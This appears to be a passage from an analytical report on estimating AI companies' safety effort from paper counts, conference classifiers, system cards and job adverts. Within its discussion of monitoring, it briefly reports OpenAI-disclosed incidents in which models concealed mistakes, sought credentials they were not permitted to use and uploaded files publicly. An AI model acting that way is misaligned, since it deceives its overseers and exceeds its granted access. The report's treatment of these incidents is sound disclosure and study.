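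The study tabulates each company's total generative AI papers but not its safety papers. Of the 1,527 papers, Google DeepMind has 969, Microsoft 369, Meta 64, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. Safety papers by company appear only in a chart, which splits them by category and omits the numbers for categories with fewer than ten papers. OpenAI and Anthropic have so few papers that these omissions prevent a reader from calculating a reliable safety share for either.

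Strauss and colleagues found that corporate safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers dealt with areas that the study considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. A company could therefore devote a large share of its papers to safety and still publish almost nothing about the harms its products cause in use.

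### From 0.3% to 8.3% at three conferences

The newest dataset is the conference tracker behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*. It covers every paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 at the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, except for NeurIPS 2026, which has not yet taken place. Of the 55,794 papers, 2,328 (4.2%) are labelled as safety research.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, meaning misalignment and the risks of frontier models; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. A paper on biased hiring software or on chatbots that invent facts would normally fall outside the safety class, though ETO could count either as safety research. The tracker's creators publish their instructions to the model and its reasoning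 for every paper, so anyone can look up a doubtful case. Their write-up gives no precision or recall, and they acknowledge that the boundaries between the classes are fuzzy.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
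| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold while the conferences grew about fourfold, so safety's share of papers rose 25-fold. The missing NeurIPS papers probably have little effect on the 2026 percentage, because the safety share is similar at all three conferences. Interpretability is the largest subject over the eight years (657 papers), followed by training models to behave as intended (457) and adversarial robustness (298).

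The early figures look too low, however. Toner and Acharya found that research on adversarial examples took off around 2017 and was growing rapidly by 2020, with thousands of papers. The subject was popular at machine-learning conferences, yet the tracker has only nine safety papers for 2019. Most of the older work, which was largely about fooling image-recognition systems, is presumably in one of the other three classes. The safety label reflects the concerns of 2026 and fits research from 2019 less well, even where the researchers considered it safety work. A broader label would give a higher starting point and a less steep rise, but it probably wouldn't remove the rise altogether, because the count went from 101 to 999 between 2023 and 2026, when the vocabulary changed much less.

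### Why the shares run from 2% to 15%

How broadly each source defines safety can't explain the order of the results. ETO has the lowest share despite using one of the two broad definitions, and the tracker's share is twice as high even though its definition is the narrowest.

That reversal arises because the datasets cover different years. ETO's first estimate covers 2017 to 2022, while 71% of the tracker's papers date from 2023 or later, when the safety share was much higher. Restricting the tracker to 2019 to 2022 leaves 114 safety papers out of 16,042, or 0.7%. Over roughly the same period, the tracker's narrow definition therefore gives about a third of the share that ETO's broad one does. A narrower definition should give a lower share, but the venues also differ, so the definition does not account for the whole gap.

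Matching the years doesn't narrow the gap between the tracker's figure and that of Strauss and colleagues. From 2020 to 2024, nearly the same period as theirs, the tracker's safety share is 2.0%, compared with 12% for their whole collection. The gap must come from differences in the definition, the denominator and the kinds of publication included.

In ETO's data, safety's share of AI research rises from 2% to 7% as the denominator narrows from the whole world to one large American company, with the definition of safety unchanged. The 2% is the share of all AI research worldwide, which includes a huge number of papers that apply AI to medicine, farming or engineering, whose authors had no particular reason to write about safety. Safety accounts for 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study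 finds little research*, and 7% of Microsoft's AI papers. These figures cover slightly different periods.

Strauss and colleagues narrow the set of papers further, to those on generative AI from eleven prominent institutions. This removes a lot of older work on robots and image recognition from the denominator and keeps work on systems that write and converse, which raise many of the questions that safety researchers now study. Their broad definition of safety, which includes privacy and many kinds of testing, also enlarges the numerator.

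The estimates also depend on which types of publication are counted. ETO includes journal articles, working papers and preprints from every discipline. The tracker includes only papers that passed a conference's review, so it excludes unsubmitted and unreleased work. Strauss and colleagues added research posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, which the other two projects would not normally include.

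| Papers in the denominator | Years | Definition of safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research worldwide | 2017–2022 | Broad | 2% |
| AI research by American authors | 2017–2021 | Broad | 5% |
| Microsoft's AI research | 2019–2024 | Broad | 7% |
| Three conferences | 2019–2022 | Narrow | 0.7% |
| Three conferences | 2019–2026 | Narrow | 4.2% |
| Three conferences | 2026 | Narrow | 8.3% |
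| Generative AI papers, six universities | 2020–March 2025 | Broad, with privacy | 12% |
| Generative AI papers, five companies | 2020–March 2025 | Broad, with privacy | 15% |

The rows measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Someone could correctly quote 2% to call the field negligent or 15% to defend the companies.

### The field's share and a company's share

All these percentages except Microsoft's 7% pool the work of many institutions, so they can't be used to work out any one company's safety share. In ETO's worldwide count, the leading company's 363 articles are well under 1% of the total. The worldwide safety share would still have rounded to 2% if that company had published no safety research, or twice as much.

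Pooling only companies still obscures differences between them. OpenAI and Anthropic together have 126 of the 1,527 corporate papers that Strauss and colleagues counted by authorship. If all 126 were about safety, the other three companies would have 129 safety papers out of 1,401, or 9%. If none were, the other three companies' share would be 18%. The overall corporate share of 17% is consistent with both cases and mainly reflects Google DeepMind, which wrote almost two-thirds of the papers.

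Trends have the same weakness. In the Almanac, safety articles with American authors grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while those with Chinese authors grew by 365% and those with Indian authors by 1,481%. The field's rapid growth therefore owes relatively little to the United States, where most of the frontier companies are based. The conference tracker's creators searched its safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders that included the frontier companies. They found links in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 (16%) of the 954 they could retrieve from 2026. Most of the new safety papers came from researchers with no such link, so the rise to 8.3% is not evidence that any frontier company increased its effort.

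A company's share can still be compared with a pooled share if the same classifier produced both from the same kind of publication over the same years. Comparing Microsoft's 7% with the world's 2% roughly meets these conditions, although the 5% for American authors is probably a fairer baseline. Strauss and colleagues' 15% does not meet them because it comes from a different collection and uses a different label.

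### Crediting a paper to a company

To work out a company's own share, an analyst has to decide which papers belong to it, and many papers have authors from several institutions. Take a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at the University of Toronto. Here is what each institution would receive under three methods:

| Method | OpenAI | Stanford | Toronto | Total |
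|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any affiliation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional authorship | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Primary attribution, if OpenAI led | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a paper counts once for every institution its authors list, a paper from three institutions is counted three times, and the institutions' totals can add up to far more than the number of papers. Fractional authorship avoids this, and Strauss and colleagues used it for most of their results. Primary attribution also avoids it, but someone has to judge who led the work.

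Google DeepMind staff, for example, worked on 107 of the safety papers in the tracker, but the company led only 42 of them. The tracker's creators could retrieve the full text of about 2,300 conference safety papers. Google DeepMind's share of these is 4.7% if we count every paper its staff worked on, or 1.8% if we count only the papers it led.

A fractional count of authorship would usually fall between the two. The tracker gives no fractional figures, but if Google DeepMind supplied one author in five on the 65 papers that others led and four in five on the 42 that it led, it would receive credit for 13 papers from the first group and about 34 from the second, or 47 in all. Fractional counting is probably the best of the three methods for estimating effort, because it gives some credit for collaboration without counting a single co-author as a whole project. It still assumes that every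 author worked equally hard.

The counting method can also change a ranking. AI companies dominate when papers are counted by any affiliation, but counting by primary attribution puts MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, first with 48 papers and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, second with 46. The tracker's creators say that their classifier was deliberately lenient towards non-corporate organisations, so Mila became the primary organisation on some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored, while companies had to lead a paper to get the credit. Fellowship programmes, including one that Anthropic runs, got credit even when a paper mentioned them only in its acknowledgements.

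The tracker's creators looked for affiliations only in the safety papers, so their data don't show how many conference papers Google DeepMind published on other subjects. The company counts of 107 and 42 therefore can't be converted into shares of total conference papers.

Fractional counts also depend on small decisions about how to assign authors to institutions. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to a single institution, and when an author listed several, they chose one of the eleven they were studying. A Toronto professor who spends one day a week at Google would count entirely as Google's, because Toronto is not among the eleven. This probably gives the companies somewhat too much credit. Fractional counting also raised the corporate safety share from 15% to 17%, because it reduced the companies' count of safety papers by a third and their count of other papers by 41%. On average,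 the companies' own staff made up a larger share of the authors on safety papers than on their other papers.

### Papers missing from the databases

All of these methods depend on the database recording where authors work. Strauss and colleagues report that OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic. They searched it using a standard identifier for each organisation, so the search could also have missed papers whose authors the database had not linked to the company. If they had relied on OpenAlex alone, they would have counted none of Anthropic's 62 papers. They could not have detected the error from the result alone, because a search also returns zero for a company that publishes nothing.

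Strauss and colleagues filled the gap by collecting research from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI and adding those companies' papers from a list compiled by Delaney and colleagues. This was sensible, but the list included only safety papers, so any that the website search had missed would raise a company's safety share without a matching addition to its other research. Strauss and colleagues did not do the same for Meta, and they say their data probably understate corporate research as a result. Meta's 64 papers on generative AI over five years do look low beside the 124 on safety alone that ETO credits to the company, even allowing for ETO's wider subject and its counting a paper in full when only one author is from Meta.

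Even after the repair, the collection lacked the final version of OpenAI's best-known paper on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. The omission barely changes the number of papers, but it would have made any citation-based measure of influence badly wrong, because OpenAI's total in the study was 17,709 citations.

ETO's larger collection has no author data for 21% of its articles and no abstract for 51%, so the classifier has little more than a title for many of them. The ten leading countries in the Almanac account for at most 57% of the safety articles, so at least 43% come from other countries or have no recorded country. ETO also doesn't combine a company's divisions. It can treat "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" as separate organisations if authors list them as employers, which would lower the ranking of a company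 with many divisions. Data for the two most recent years may also be substantially incomplete, so any recent decline in a count is suspect.

Missing records need not distort a company's safety share if they affect safety papers and other papers equally, but no share can be calculated if all of the company's papers are missing. ETO now offers its safety labels for OpenAlex as a free download, described in ETO's *Documentation* for the release. An outsider can combine these labels with OpenAlex's affiliation data to calculate a safety share for any company the database covers. This should give a usable number for Microsoft, but not for Anthropic unless OpenAlex has added Anthropic's papers since Strauss and colleagues found none.

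## How unpublished work distorts publication counts

A better search can find public papers that a database misses, but not work that a company never releases. Unpublished safety work makes a company's safety effort look smaller than it is. Unpublished capabilities work, meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper to run, makes safety's share of the company's research look larger than it is, because that work is missing from the total.

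### The observed share

The size of both errors depends on the publication rate, which is the fraction of a given kind of research that a company releases publicly. Let S be the effort a company puts into safety research and C the effort it puts into all its other research. Let p be the publication rate for safety research and q the rate for the rest. If each unit of published effort produces the same number of papers, then

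observed share = pS / (pS + qC)

The figures in this table are invented. In both periods, the company spends 10 units of effort on safety research and 90 on other research, so its true safety share is 10%.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Publication rate for safety research (p) | 60% | 60% |
| Publication rate for other research (q) | 30% | 10% |
| Published safety research | 6 | 6 |
| Published other research | 27 | 9 |
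| Observed safety share | 18% | 40% |

The observed share more than doubles, although the company did the same work in both periods. On a plot, the company would appear to be turning towards safety, when it had only stopped publishing most of its other research.

A plain count of safety papers would have exposed the mistake, because it stays at 6 however many capabilities papers the company withholds. But each safety paper the company withholds lowers the count. If the company later halved its publication rates for both kinds of research, the count would fall to 3 while the observed share stayed at 40%. Analysts who report both the count and the share can therefore catch some errors they would miss with only one.

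The formula also shows what outsiders would need in order to correct a share. Among published papers, the ratio of safety research to other research is the true ratio multiplied by p/q, so they need to know only how many times likelier safety research is to be published, not both rates. Strauss and colleagues' collection has 383 corporate safety papers and 2,157 others, a share of 15%. Here is what that would imply about effort under four invented values of p/q:

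| Publication rate for safety research, relative to other research (p/q) | Implied true safety share |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 26% |
| Equal | 15% |
| Three times as high | 5.6% |
| Six times as high | 2.9% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth. The five companies in the collection probably also differ, in which case no single correction would suit them all.

### Whether a delay explains the gap

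The commenter on Finke's analysis who raised the problem of DeepMind's science papers thought the most important question was what fraction of the work on frontier language models concerns safety. The commenter thought public data could not answer it, because companies publish too little of that work.

The science papers enlarge the denominator. Suppose the invented company, in the later period, also spends 50 units of effort on science and publishes 60% of it. The observed share falls from 40% to 13% (6 out of 45), which is close to the true 10% for its language-model research only because two large errors nearly cancel. An analyst who reasonably removed the science papers would get 40% again, which is further from the truth.

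Finke replied that he would have expected outsiders to see at least the successful results, perhaps six months late. If that were right, the distortion would be small. Suppose a company's other research doubles every year and always appears six months late, while its safety research appears at once. Outsiders would see about 71% of the current level of other research, and a true safety share of 10% would look like 14%. The apparent safety share would jump when the company introduced the delay, because the delayed papers would stop appearing for half a year, but the jump would mostly disappear once they began to come out.

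Research that is never published causes the larger distortion, and competitors would most like to read the successful results. According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, one DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not picture the company today releasing the Transformer paper, which introduced the design behind today's language models in 2017. Frontier companies have stopped reporting even how many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) their new models have, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*.

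Rivals may learn unpublished results anyway. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, wrote that people at leading companies often told him staff change employers so quickly that the research might as well be published. But when employees take ideas to a new company, there is still no paper to count. The commenter's argument is therefore stronger on this point, though the commenter also allowed that companies differ and that many still publish commercially useful safety work.

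### Reported restrictions at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Most of the evidence on publication rates comes from journalists' sources, and it shows the direction of change but not its size. The best-documented case is Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarised the report as saying that the new policies required several approvals and put a six-month embargo on certain papers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) says the embargo applied to generative AI papers that the company considered strategically sensitive. DeepMind blocked some other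 papers altogether, including papers with sensitive information about its Gemini models, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could still contribute to the wider research community. In the reply Nolan reports, it didn't dispute the embargo. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, told Albergotti that because of commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore". His position makes this stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts, though he gave no figures and was speaking about the industry generally.

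Such restrictions would mainly lower q, which would raise DeepMind's observed safety share. They could produce the slight rise in Finke's curve for DeepMind without any new safety work.

But p may have fallen too. Researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had also held back work showing Google's own models performing worse and work revealing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Some research on models' weaknesses is safety research under most definitions. Finke also wrote that safety researchers he knew at DeepMind seemed to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. His account is second-hand and vague, but it is one of the few that address safety research specifically. If p and q fell together, DeepMind's count would be a worse guide to its effort than before, but its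 share might have barely changed.

The reports about OpenAI mostly concern economics. Four people told Wired in late 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects on the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two people leaving its economic research team. OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope. Both accounts appear in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, said when he left in October 2024 that he was finding it hard to publish on every subject he cared about, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

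Research on job losses falls outside most definitions of safety, including the narrow ones that Delaney and colleagues and the conference tracker use. If OpenAI withheld such papers, that would have lowered q slightly and not changed p. The alleged reason for withholding them, their findings, matters more for estimates of safety effort. A company that withholds economics research because of its findings could do the same with safety tests, but the reports don't show that OpenAI has.

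The newest dispute is directly about safety testing. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independence to outside evaluators who would work inside the companies. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, until at least October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what those evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

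These talks were still ongoing in October, so nobody knows yet what the evaluators will be free to publish. Cuts to a report would affect a publication count less than a veto would, because a shortened report still counts as one item.

### Data on falling publication

Few datasets can test these accounts. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024 across the institutions they studied, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggested competitive secrecy as one cause and DeepMind's shift from pure research to building Gemini as another. They collected papers only up to March 2025, so slow indexing of recent papers could explain part of the drop, though it wouldn't obviously affect DeepMind more than the others.

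*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) puts the share of AI papers with industry funding at 0.6% in 1998 and 9% in 2022, but reports a decline after 2020. It suggests that companies may be moving away from conferences towards cheaper and faster ways to publish. This shift would look like secrecy in any dataset that covers only conferences, even if the companies still posted everything on their own websites. Funding is also a rough measure of frontier companies' own work, because companies fund plenty of university research.

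A preprint by John Ioannidis and colleagues at Stanford University, posted in July 2026 and not yet peer reviewed, covers 317 AI start-ups valued at over $1 billion. In 2025 they led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, about 0.1%, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. Of these start-ups, 166 had never led a paper. OpenAI employs about 4,500 people, but only eight of them had written five or more of the papers in the dataset.

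That last comparison makes OpenAI look more secretive than it is. The 4,500 include salespeople, lawyers and others who would never write a research paper. The study counted only papers with a first or corresponding author from the company and left out the blog posts and technical reports that many AI companies prefer, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The study also covers only private start-ups, so it can't confirm the reported changes at Google DeepMind.

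According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of AI papers published worldwide kept growing in 2025, while the developers of the most capable systems increasingly withheld their training code and dataset sizes. Growth across the field therefore does not show that frontier companies still publish as much as they used to.

### Reasons to withhold safety research and reasons to publish it

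Delaney and colleagues list several good reasons a company may have for keeping safety research private. Details of a safeguard can help people who want to get around it. Research that makes a system safer can also make it more capable, so publishing it may help competitors or foreign governments. Turning finished work into a paper also takes time, which a team may prefer to spend on its next project.

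Patents give AI companies little protection if they publish. 许 reports that Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, contrasted AI companies with drug companies, which can patent the findings they publish. Google patented parts of its 2017 language-model design, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, said nobody paid Google for it.

These reasons apply more strongly to some subjects than to others. Delaney and colleagues thought companies could publish most interpretability research with little risk, but that it was safer to keep some research on robustness to attack private. Their count of 19 interpretability papers and 10 robustness papers could reflect what is safe to publish as much as what the companies worked on. If the companies had released 80% of their interpretability work and 40% of their robustness work (both figures are invented), they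 would have produced about 24 interpretability papers and 25 robustness papers in total.

Companies also have reasons to publish. Delaney and colleagues argue that a good reputation for safety probably helps attract staff and customers, and that effect depends on people being able to see the work. Researchers often want to publish to advance their careers, too. Tom Hurd, founder of the data company Zeki, told Nolan that DeepMind's recruitment weakened at the same time as it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. The timing alone doesn't show that the rules were the cause, and staff who spoke to Nolan also mentioned cash offers and the appeal of shares in rivals that had not yet gone public.

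Regulation can encourage or discourage publication. Published safety research may help a company persuade officials that it takes risks seriously, but Strauss and colleagues point out that companies have little incentive to publicise findings that could hurt sales or invite stricter treatment. Both incentives favour publishing reassuring results. In *AI Politics 13*, a commentary on OpenAI's unpublished research, Saunders compares the practice with that of drug companies, which for decades left failed clinical trials unpublished.

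Publication counts can misrepresent safety effort because companies publish different shares of their work. A test that finds a serious problem takes as much staff time as one that finds nothing, and often more, because somebody has to investigate. If a company withholds alarming results, it appears to do less testing as its testers find more problems. A company that does little safety research but publishes nearly all of it could also have a long list of published safety papers.

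### Safety work that rarely becomes a paper

Much safety work would produce no paper even if the company were completely open. Four kinds stand out:

- Monitoring means watching what models and their users do, in order to catch misuse or dangerous behaviour.
- Incident response means finding out what went wrong after a failure and fixing it.
- Security protects models and internal systems from theft and intrusion.
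- Pre-release testing checks a particular model before customers can use it.

These jobs mostly apply known methods to one company's systems, so they rarely produce a result that a conference would accept. Publishing the details of filters or security measures would also help attackers. Every large chatbot provider needs moderation and filtering systems, but Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on them in their entire collection, so the number of papers can't be a fair measure of how many people work on them.

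Monitoring can also use a lot of computing power while taking little of authors' time. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it uses 6% to 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the task, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. The figure is self-reported and the range is wide, but even 6% would be a substantial input that a count of papers leaves out.

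In the same week, OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the preceding six months. In some of them, models concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, or uploaded files to the public internet. OpenAI also published a framework for tracking and investigating such events. Staff had to detect each incident, reconstruct it and decide what to change. That work led to a single public disclosure, and outsiders would have seen none of it if OpenAI had kept quiet.

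This can distort publication trends as companies mature. In another invented example, a company has 100 safety staff, half doing research and half doing monitoring, security and testing. Each would produce one paper a year if all their work were published. The company publishes 80% of the research and 2% of the rest, which gives 41 papers. It then moves 20 people from research to monitoring because millions more customers now use its products. The next year it publishes about 25 papers, a drop of 38%, with the same number of safety staff. A company that moved staff to monitoring after a serious incident could easily look as if it had cut its safety effort.

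Capabilities work also includes a lot of engineering that never becomes a paper, so the denominator is undercounted too. A safety share based on papers can therefore describe at best a company's research, not its whole safety effort, even if the list of papers is complete.

### Whether system cards should count

When a company releases a major model, it normally publishes one public record of its pre-release testing, called a system card or model card. This describes the model, the tests it went through and the risks they revealed. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards from their count of research by Anthropic and OpenAI, along with product promotions and blog posts that only repeated papers.

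There is a good case for including system cards in publication counts. A card can represent months of work by a large testing team, and some contain findings that appear nowhere else. If an analyst leaves cards out, a company gets credit for dangerous-capability tests it publishes as a paper but not for the same tests reported in a system card.

Adding model cards to a list of papers creates new errors. The number of cards depends on how often a company releases models, so a company that splits one release into three versions could triple its card count without doing any more testing. If a company publishes 20 safety papers and 30 others in a year, its safety share is 40%. If it also releases 10 models and an analyst counts each card as a safety paper, the share rises to 50%. Parts of each card also describe the model's general abilities, so labelling the whole document as safety research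 would overstate the company's safety work.

Publishing a system card is also becoming less voluntary. Companies may use their system cards as the transparency reports that California's law requires. The number of cards could therefore rise because a law took effect, even if companies do the same amount of testing.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 shows that the publication of model cards can be a poor guide to testing. On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it had published no model card, according to Fortune (2025). Google published a report later that month, which an AI governance expert called "meager", according to a headline on Fortune's *DeepMind Technologies* page. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its safety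 commitments with the release, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025). OpenAI had also released its Deep Research system weeks before publishing the card for it.

An outsider counting model cards in early April would have recorded no testing for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Google said it had finished the tests. The missing card was evidence that Google had been slow to disclose, but an outsider couldn't tell from it whether the testing was also late.

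It is probably best to count system cards separately from papers and to record details such as which dangers the company tested for, whether outsiders took part, and how many days before or after the model's release the card appeared. A reader could then see whether a company had started testing for a new danger or had stopped inviting outside testers. Even a detailed card rarely gives the number of testers or the time they spent, so it is better evidence of what a company tested than of how much effort the testing took.

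## Tallies of job advertisements

Engineers who run monitoring systems and analysts who investigate misuse rarely write papers, but companies still have to recruit them, so job advertisements reveal some safety work that publication counts miss. Adverts also provide earlier evidence than papers, because companies post them before the work starts. But an advert doesn't show that the company hired anyone, and few people who count adverts have set out to measure safety.

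### From a careers page to a percentage

Many AI companies manage recruitment with software from firms such as Greenhouse, Lever and Ashby. Greenhouse offers a public, machine-readable feed of each company's offices, departments and published jobs. To make a tally, an analyst downloads the feed on a chosen date and sorts the jobs into categories by department, title or full description. The analyst then divides the number of safety jobs by the total to get the safety share of open roles. Repeating the tally later with the same rules gives a trend.

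Analysts have to collect job adverts while they are still online, because companies delete old ones. FirstIn, a small commercial tracker, keeps a daily record for this reason. Its *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026) showed 749 open roles at OpenAI on August 21, 2026.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published a tally of job advertisements based on data from early March 2026. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) mainly examines what the companies were building and whom they hoped to sell it to. It reports a sharp rise in sales-related roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

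| Share of all open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales-related, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales-related, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Technical roles helping customers adopt AI, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Technical roles helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson don't report what share of job advertisements are for safety roles. Their research figures can't be used as a substitute, because research includes much work on making models more capable, and many safety jobs, such as investigating misuse, are in other departments. They also give no earlier figures for research, so readers can't tell whether its share fell.

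Additional sales openings lower safety's share of job advertisements, just as additional product posts lower its share of publications. If a hypothetical company's sales roles rose from 17% to 31% of its openings while the number of openings of every other kind stayed the same, a safety share of 5% would fall to 4.2%.

The article doesn't link to its data, but its figures allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's total job openings. OpenAI had 21 openings for its chip project, which Denain and Hutcheson put at 3% of its listed roles. That implies about 700 openings in total, or between 600 and 840 allowing for rounding. Calculating the safety share would also require a count of safety openings from another source.

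### Tallies that include a safety category

One tally provides such counts, but it is a weak source. *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026) is an anonymous website whose creators collected 3,156 adverts from 25 companies in May 2026 and sorted them into 14 categories. The site's summary gives counts for some categories and percentages for others, so readers can estimate each company's total openings. For example, it lists 91 Anthropic roles as 21% of the company's openings, which implies a total of about 430.

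| | All openings (approximate) | "Safety & Alignment" | "Trust & Safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 430 | 18 (4%) | 48 (11%) |
| Google DeepMind | 67 | 6 (9%) | Not given |
| OpenAI | 670 | Not given | 58 (9%) |

Trust and safety usually means enforcing a product's rules against fraud, abuse and other misuse. Counting it as safety work raises Anthropic's safety share from 4% to 15%.

The site gives no error rates for its labels, and its commentary goes well beyond the data. For example, it describes OpenAI's trust and safety hiring as a requirement for government contracts, "not mission", but counting adverts can't show why a company is hiring. The totals do look plausible, since sales-related roles make up about 30% of openings at Anthropic and 29% at OpenAI, close to what Denain and Hutcheson found two months earlier.

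In the table, safety and alignment roles make up a larger share of job adverts at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's total includes many sales jobs. DeepMind advertises almost none because Google's existing sales organisation sells DeepMind's models. Removing the 130 sales roles from Anthropic's total raises its share from 4% to 6%. DeepMind's 9% is also based on only six adverts, and two fewer would lower it to about 6%.

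Another tally shows how easily an automated count can go wrong. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter post, used Claude Code to collect and sort the adverts at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. It reported that Anthropic had the most safety openings and that OpenAI's alignment team "isn't publicly hiring". The post described this as consistent with OpenAI's decision to disband its Superalignment team.

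There are several reasons to doubt that result. The safety category combined AI safety with trust and safety and ordinary security engineering, while alignment and interpretability jobs were counted as research. The post reports that DeepMind was the only one of the three with hardware openings, yet it predicts an OpenAI device because OpenAI was hiring camera engineers. FirstIn lists an OpenAI advert for "Researcher, Alignment" that had been open for two years by August 2026, so the newsletter's author should have found it unless OpenAI took it down for a while. The program may have missed part of OpenAI's careers page, in which case the absence of alignment jobs is weak evidence about the company.

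### A hand-picked board and a full feed

80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, has run a job board for long enough to track trends. The board listed an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, according to the nonprofit's early 2025 article *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. The article also reports that safety-relevant postings fell at OpenAI and rose at Google DeepMind over the previous year, but it gives no numbers for either company.

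A job board of this kind lists only the vacancies that its staff recommend. They regularly check the careers pages of organisations they know and usually spend less than a minute on each role. 80,000 Hours warns that large organisations may be underrepresented because they have too many vacancies to review. A change in the number of listings can therefore result from a change in the employer's hiring, in the staff's opinion of the employer, or in how much time staff had to review vacancies.

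The job board's staff changed their view of OpenAI's roles during the period that the trend covers. In July 2024, a forum user argued that the board should stop listing the company's jobs altogether (Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*). The person who runs the board replied that it had already dropped OpenAI jobs with a looser connection to safety and listed only those in information security and direct safety work. As a made-up example, suppose OpenAI advertised 40 relevant roles both before and after that decision, and half of them had only the looser connection. The board's count would have fallen from 40 to 20 with no change at OpenAI.

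OpenAI may well have advertised fewer safety jobs too, since it had just disbanded a safety team, but the board's trend is poor evidence of this because the stricter rule alone would have produced a decline. The increase at DeepMind is less suspect because the staff reported no similar change there. But 80,000 Hours says it has become better at finding jobs over the years, which would raise the count for any company it hadn't covered fully.

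In March 2026, the 80,000 Hours board listed 30 safety, policy and security roles at OpenAI. That is 4% of the roughly 700 openings in Epoch's count, or between 3.6% and 5% given the rounding. The 30 roles are ones that a single nonprofit recommends, and they include some in policy and security, so this share isn't comparable with the 9% for trust and safety alone.

The opposite approach is to take every job from the employer's own hiring system. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) did this on June 17, 2026 for eight organisations devoted to AI safety, and found 69 open roles. It aimed to measure how many were within reach of people early in their careers, and found that 6% were. The selection of jobs doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the employer, and the project publishes its rules and raw data, so others can repeat the count.

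Even complete feeds don't cover every organisation. The project's *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that four more organisations, including Redwood Research and GovAI, were missing from the snapshot because their vacancies were on pages without a machine-readable feed. Sorting the jobs is also difficult. *Method & limitations* (2026) describes a program that looked for the years of experience each job required. An early version also picked up the years in visa rules and in bans on working for competitors.

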